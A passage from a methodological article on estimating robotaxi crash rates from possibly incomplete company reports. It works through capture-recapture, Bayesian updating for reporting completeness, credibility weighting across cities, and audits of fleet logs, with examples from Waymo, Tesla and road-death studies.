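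Total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (n₁₂ + 1) − 1

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *n*₁₂ is the number of events on both. The estimated total is 61 × 31 ÷ 25 − 1, or about 75. The two lists contain 66 different events between them, so about nine are on neither. Allowing for chance, the total could be as high as 84, and the company's list could be anywhere from 71% to 91% complete.

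Samuel, Sankhulani and colleagues (2012) used this method in *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* to estimate road deaths in the Lilongwe district of Malawi. A hospital registry listed 97 deaths and police files listed 143, with 36 deaths appearing in both. The estimated total was 380 deaths, and by that estimate the police had recorded only about 38% of them.

The result depended heavily on what counted as a match. Samuel and colleagues compared each victim's sex and age, the type of injury, the place and the time, and allowed one of these to be missing. When they required ages to match, the estimated death rate more than doubled, because the hospital didn't know many victims' ages, so those deaths could no longer be matched. Robotaxi researchers would have similar trouble matching crashes, since the public federal files omit the day and street of each crash.

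Anyone can check the arithmetic from the three counts. In January 2026, *PLOS One* retracted a similar study of Ethiopian road deaths because the study's published counts didn't produce its estimates (*Retraction*, 2026).

### Why severe events make the estimate too low

Capture-recapture assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that an event on one list is no more likely to be on the other. Severe events usually violate this assumption, because a crash that draws an ambulance and a crowd will probably be recorded on both lists. A scrape in an empty street may not be recorded on either.

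Suppose 24 of the company's 60 events were severe and the rest were minor. Analysing the two groups separately gives a very different answer from analysing all 60 events together.

| | Company's list | Public list | On both | Estimated total | Company's list is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe events | 24 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 100% complete |
| Minor events | 36 | 10 | 4 | 80 | 45% complete |
| Both groups added | 60 | 30 | 24 | 104 | 57% complete |
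| Calculated without grouping | 60 | 30 | 24 | 75 | 80% complete |

Most of the events that appear in both lists are severe, so the 80% figure mainly reflects how well the company records severe events. Minor events missing from both lists cannot be detected from the overlap.

Grouping by severity relies on a milder assumption, that the two lists are independent within each group. *drpop* (2021), which introduces software for these estimates, likewise assumes independence only among cases with the same recorded characteristics. Events in the same group can still differ in how likely they are to be recorded. For example, a minor event on a busy street is more likely to reach both lists than one on a quiet street. In Malawi, grouping the deaths by sex, type of road user, or number of victims or vehicles changed the estimated total only slightly, to between 364 and 396.

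An analyst who can't remove the dependence can at least test how much it matters. Let θ be the number of times higher the odds are that the company lists an event if the public list includes it. With 36 events only on the company's list and 6 only on the public one, the number missing from both is:

θ × 36 × 6 / 24 = 9θ

If the lists are independent, θ is 1 and the total is 75. If θ is 2, the total is 84 and the company's list is 71% complete. If θ is 5, the total is 111 and the company's list is 54% complete. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) proposes a more formal version, in which the researcher sets limits on the dependence and gets a range of totals instead of one.

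Cases can also pass from one list to the other. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call a case "precaptured" if one source passed it to the next, because its appearance on both lists then doesn't help estimate how many cases are missing. This happens with robotaxis when a bystander's video alerts a company to a crash, or when a public database copies a company's filing. If 8 of the 24 shared events reached the company only through public videos, then the company found 52 by itself, 16 of which were on the public list, and the estimated total rises from 75 to about 96.

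Dependence can also be negative. Senator Markey's office warned that a severe crash could destroy a Tesla's transmitting equipment. Such a crash may appear in the news but not on the company's list, which makes the overlap between the two sources too small and the estimated total too high.

Adding a third list is often recommended, but the estimated total can still depend on the choice of model. Jones and colleagues examined English treatment, arrest and probation records covering 192,551 problem drug users. Four models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model selected the one with the highest estimate, which experts considered infeasible. The researchers recommend finding out how cases move between sources before choosing a model.

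For robotaxi crashes, police files would make a better second list than news stories or the City of Austin's unvalidated log. They cover more events, and their exact times and places would make matching easier. A very short list is nearly useless even if it is independent. If the public list had three events, two of them also on the company's list of 60, the estimated total would be about 80, but the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 61 to nearly 120.

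### Updating a rate when the count may be incomplete

Bayesian updating combines what someone believed before seeing the data (the prior) with the data themselves. For crash rates, the usual prior is a gamma distribution, which has two settings, *a* and *b*. It works as though the analyst had already seen *a* crashes in *b* million miles. After *x* more crashes in *m* million miles, the new estimate is:

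Rate = (a + x) / (b + m)

Suppose a regulator starts with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.5. The expected rate is 4 crashes per million miles, close to the human rate, but the regulator is very unsure and considers anything from about 0.5 to 11 plausible. After IIHS's 64 crashes in 50 million miles, the estimate is 66 ÷ 50.5, or 1.31 crashes per million miles, with a 95% range of 1.01 to 1.64. The data outweigh the prior.

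If the company's list contains only a fraction *c* of the crashes, the count comes in effect from fewer miles, and the formula becomes:

Rate = (a + x) / (b + c × m)

The regulator rarely knows *c*, but outside reports can help estimate it. If an independent set of 30 crashes includes 24 that the company filed, *c* is probably between about 62% and 90%. The calculation then averages over the plausible values. The four assumptions that the table applies to the IIHS count are hypothetical, because IIHS did not check Waymo's filings in this way.

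| Assumed completeness | Crashes per million miles | 95% range | Reduction from the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.31 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 68% (60% to 75%) |
| Exactly 80% | 1.63 | 1.3 to 2.0 | 60% (50% to 69%) |
| Uncertain, with 24 of 30 outside crashes found | 1.70 | 1.2 to 2.3 | 58% (43% to 69%) |
| Anywhere from 50% to 100% | 1.88 | 1.2 to 2.8 | 54% (31% to 71%) |

Distrusting the company's list raises the estimated rate and widens the range, which is about two and a half times as wide in the last row as in the first. Waymo still does better than human drivers in every row, so a sceptic would need evidence that its list is much less than half complete.

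More driving doesn't remove this uncertainty. With ten times as many miles and crashes, the range in the first row would shrink to about 1.2 to 1.4, but the range in the last row would still be about 1.3 to 2.6. The count depends only on the crash rate multiplied by the completeness, so the company's own data can't separate the two, however much of it there is. A few dozen well-matched police reports could therefore reduce the uncertainty more than another hundred million miles of driving.

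The method fails if the crashes in the outside reports are unrepresentative. If all 30 were severe, finding 24 of them would show little about the minor crashes, and the third row would be too favorable to the company. If a crash is on the company's list only because of an outside report, an analyst also shouldn't count that report as independent confirmation that the list is complete.

### Borrowing evidence from other cities

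Insurers often have to set a price for a group with little history of its own. They use a credibility weight, *Z*, to mix the group's own record with that of similar groups:

Z = n / (n + k)

Estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

Here *n* is the amount of experience, such as miles driven, and *k* is the amount at which a group's own record gets half the weight. *k* should be small when groups differ greatly from one another and large when their records are noisy.

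In the insurance-pricing paper from June 2026, Jang gave Austin's record a weight of 12% and Phoenix's 46%, which implies a *k* of about 56 million miles. Austin had 10.15 reported crashes per million miles, and the average for the four cities was 5.59. The blended estimate for Austin is therefore 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59, or about 6.1.

This was probably closer to the truth than Austin's own figure, which seems to have been based on too few miles. Jang divided Waymo's recent miles among the cities according to their shares of all the miles driven up to December 2025, which gave Austin 7.3 million. But Waymo's mileage was growing much faster in Austin than in the older cities. According to Waymo's latest figures, its total in Austin roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 21.1 million. Its cars there probably drove at least 13 million miles in the period Jang studied, which would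 make their rate less than 6, close to the average.

The choice of *k* depends on a judgement about why rates change. Jang treated differences between calendar quarters and software versions within a city as noise, which made *k* large. If chance were the only source of variation within a city, *k* would be less than 1 million miles, and Austin's own record would get about 90% of the weight. If a software update changed how the cars drive, treating that change as noise would hide it.

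Jang also forecast crash rates for cities where Waymo had little or no record. For Boston, the forecast was 1.18 crashes per million miles, falling to 0.55 after a first million miles without a crash and rising to 2.19 after three crashes. These figures look too low, because none of the four existing cities had a rate below 2.9. In the model, the software version behind 99% of the crashes had a rate about six times the typical one, and the forecasts seem to leave out this higher rate. Jang describes three crashes in the first million miles as an adverse result, but that would match the rate in Phoenix, the lowest of the four cities.

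The borrowed record also has to measure the outcome being estimated. The cities Jang studied had about 5.4 reported crashes per million miles, while Waymo had only about 0.43 liability claims per million miles in the insurance study. An insurer would need to use claims rather than reported crashes.

Credibility weighting is useful when a robotaxi company enters a new city, because one bad month there shouldn't outweigh years of driving elsewhere with the same software. But it can hide a real local problem. If cars in one city keep stopping on tram tracks, and no other city in the pool has trams, the average from the other cities is irrelevant to that problem. Local incident reports can reveal the problem long before the city has enough mileage for its own figures to get much weight.

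### Using an incident to start an audit

After an incident is reported, a regulator can estimate how often similar encounters go wrong by asking the company for every such encounter in its fleet's logs, including those in which nothing went wrong. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo note that automated vehicles generate an unprecedented volume of real-time data, so a company may be able to provide the records for this estimate, which no city could do for human drivers.

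Suppose a verified video shows a robotaxi driving over a fire hose. The regulator asks for every occasion in the past six months when one of the company's cars came within 200 feet of an active fire scene. The logs contain 2,000 other encounters, and the cars failed in six of them. The estimated failure rate is 0.3%, with a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 0.65%. The calculation leaves out the original incident because that failure prompted the investigation. Including it would matter more in a small audit. If there were 100 other encounters and no failures among them, it would raise the estimate to about 1%, although the other encounters show only that the rate is probably below 3%.

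The search must not depend on the software that may have failed. If a car didn't recognise a fire scene, its log may not contain the words "fire scene", so a search for those words would miss the most important cases. Auditors can avoid this by taking the times and places of fires from dispatch records and comparing them with the cars' positions. The same approach would work for school buses, because school districts know their routes and stops.

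Auditors should also watch a random sample of the encounters that the company classed as uneventful, and the sample may have to be large. If they watched 300 of the remaining 1,994 and found no failures, there could still be about 18 among the rest, three times as many as the company had identified. They would have to watch about 800 and find none to be 95% confident that there were fewer than six.

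NHTSA asked Waymo for this kind of count in the school bus case but hasn't published one. An encounter count would also show quickly whether a repair had worked. If cars failed at 0.5% of stopped buses before an update, 600 encounters without a failure afterwards would be good evidence that the rate had fallen. Showing a tenfold improvement would take about 6,000 such encounters. Waymo reports thousands of encounters a week, so it could probably produce this evidence in a few weeks during the school term.

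An audit can test a company's reporting as well as its driving. Claims Journal (2025) reported in August that NHTSA was examining why Tesla had filed several crash reports months late, when the rules generally required them within one or five days. According to the agency, Tesla blamed its data collection and said it had fixed the problem. In a letter to Tesla that October, NHTSA (2025) described "numerous" late reports and formally requested information.

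A technical fault is a plausible explanation for Tesla's late reports, which don't prove that it was hiding crashes. But late reports can make the newest months in the federal files look safer than they were. Public lists have the same problem. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days for automated-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database. Analysts should therefore wait for late reports, or estimate how many are still to come, before concluding that crashes have fallen.

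### Matching the question to the evidence

The best evidence depends on what someone wants to know.

| Question | Evidence that should dominate | Evidence that can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| How often do the cars crash or hurt people? | A per-mile rate that outsiders can recalculate, compared with a matched human benchmark | Police and insurance records of crashes missing from the company's list |
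| What kind of failure is it? | Video, vehicle logs and investigators' findings from individual incidents | Counts of similar encounters, which show whether the failure is isolated |
| Was it fixed? | Failures per encounter before and after the repair | A verified repeat, which shows that the repair is incomplete |
| Is the company candid? | Its reports compared with independent records of the same events | An audit of late, missing or altered reports, including the company's explanation for them |
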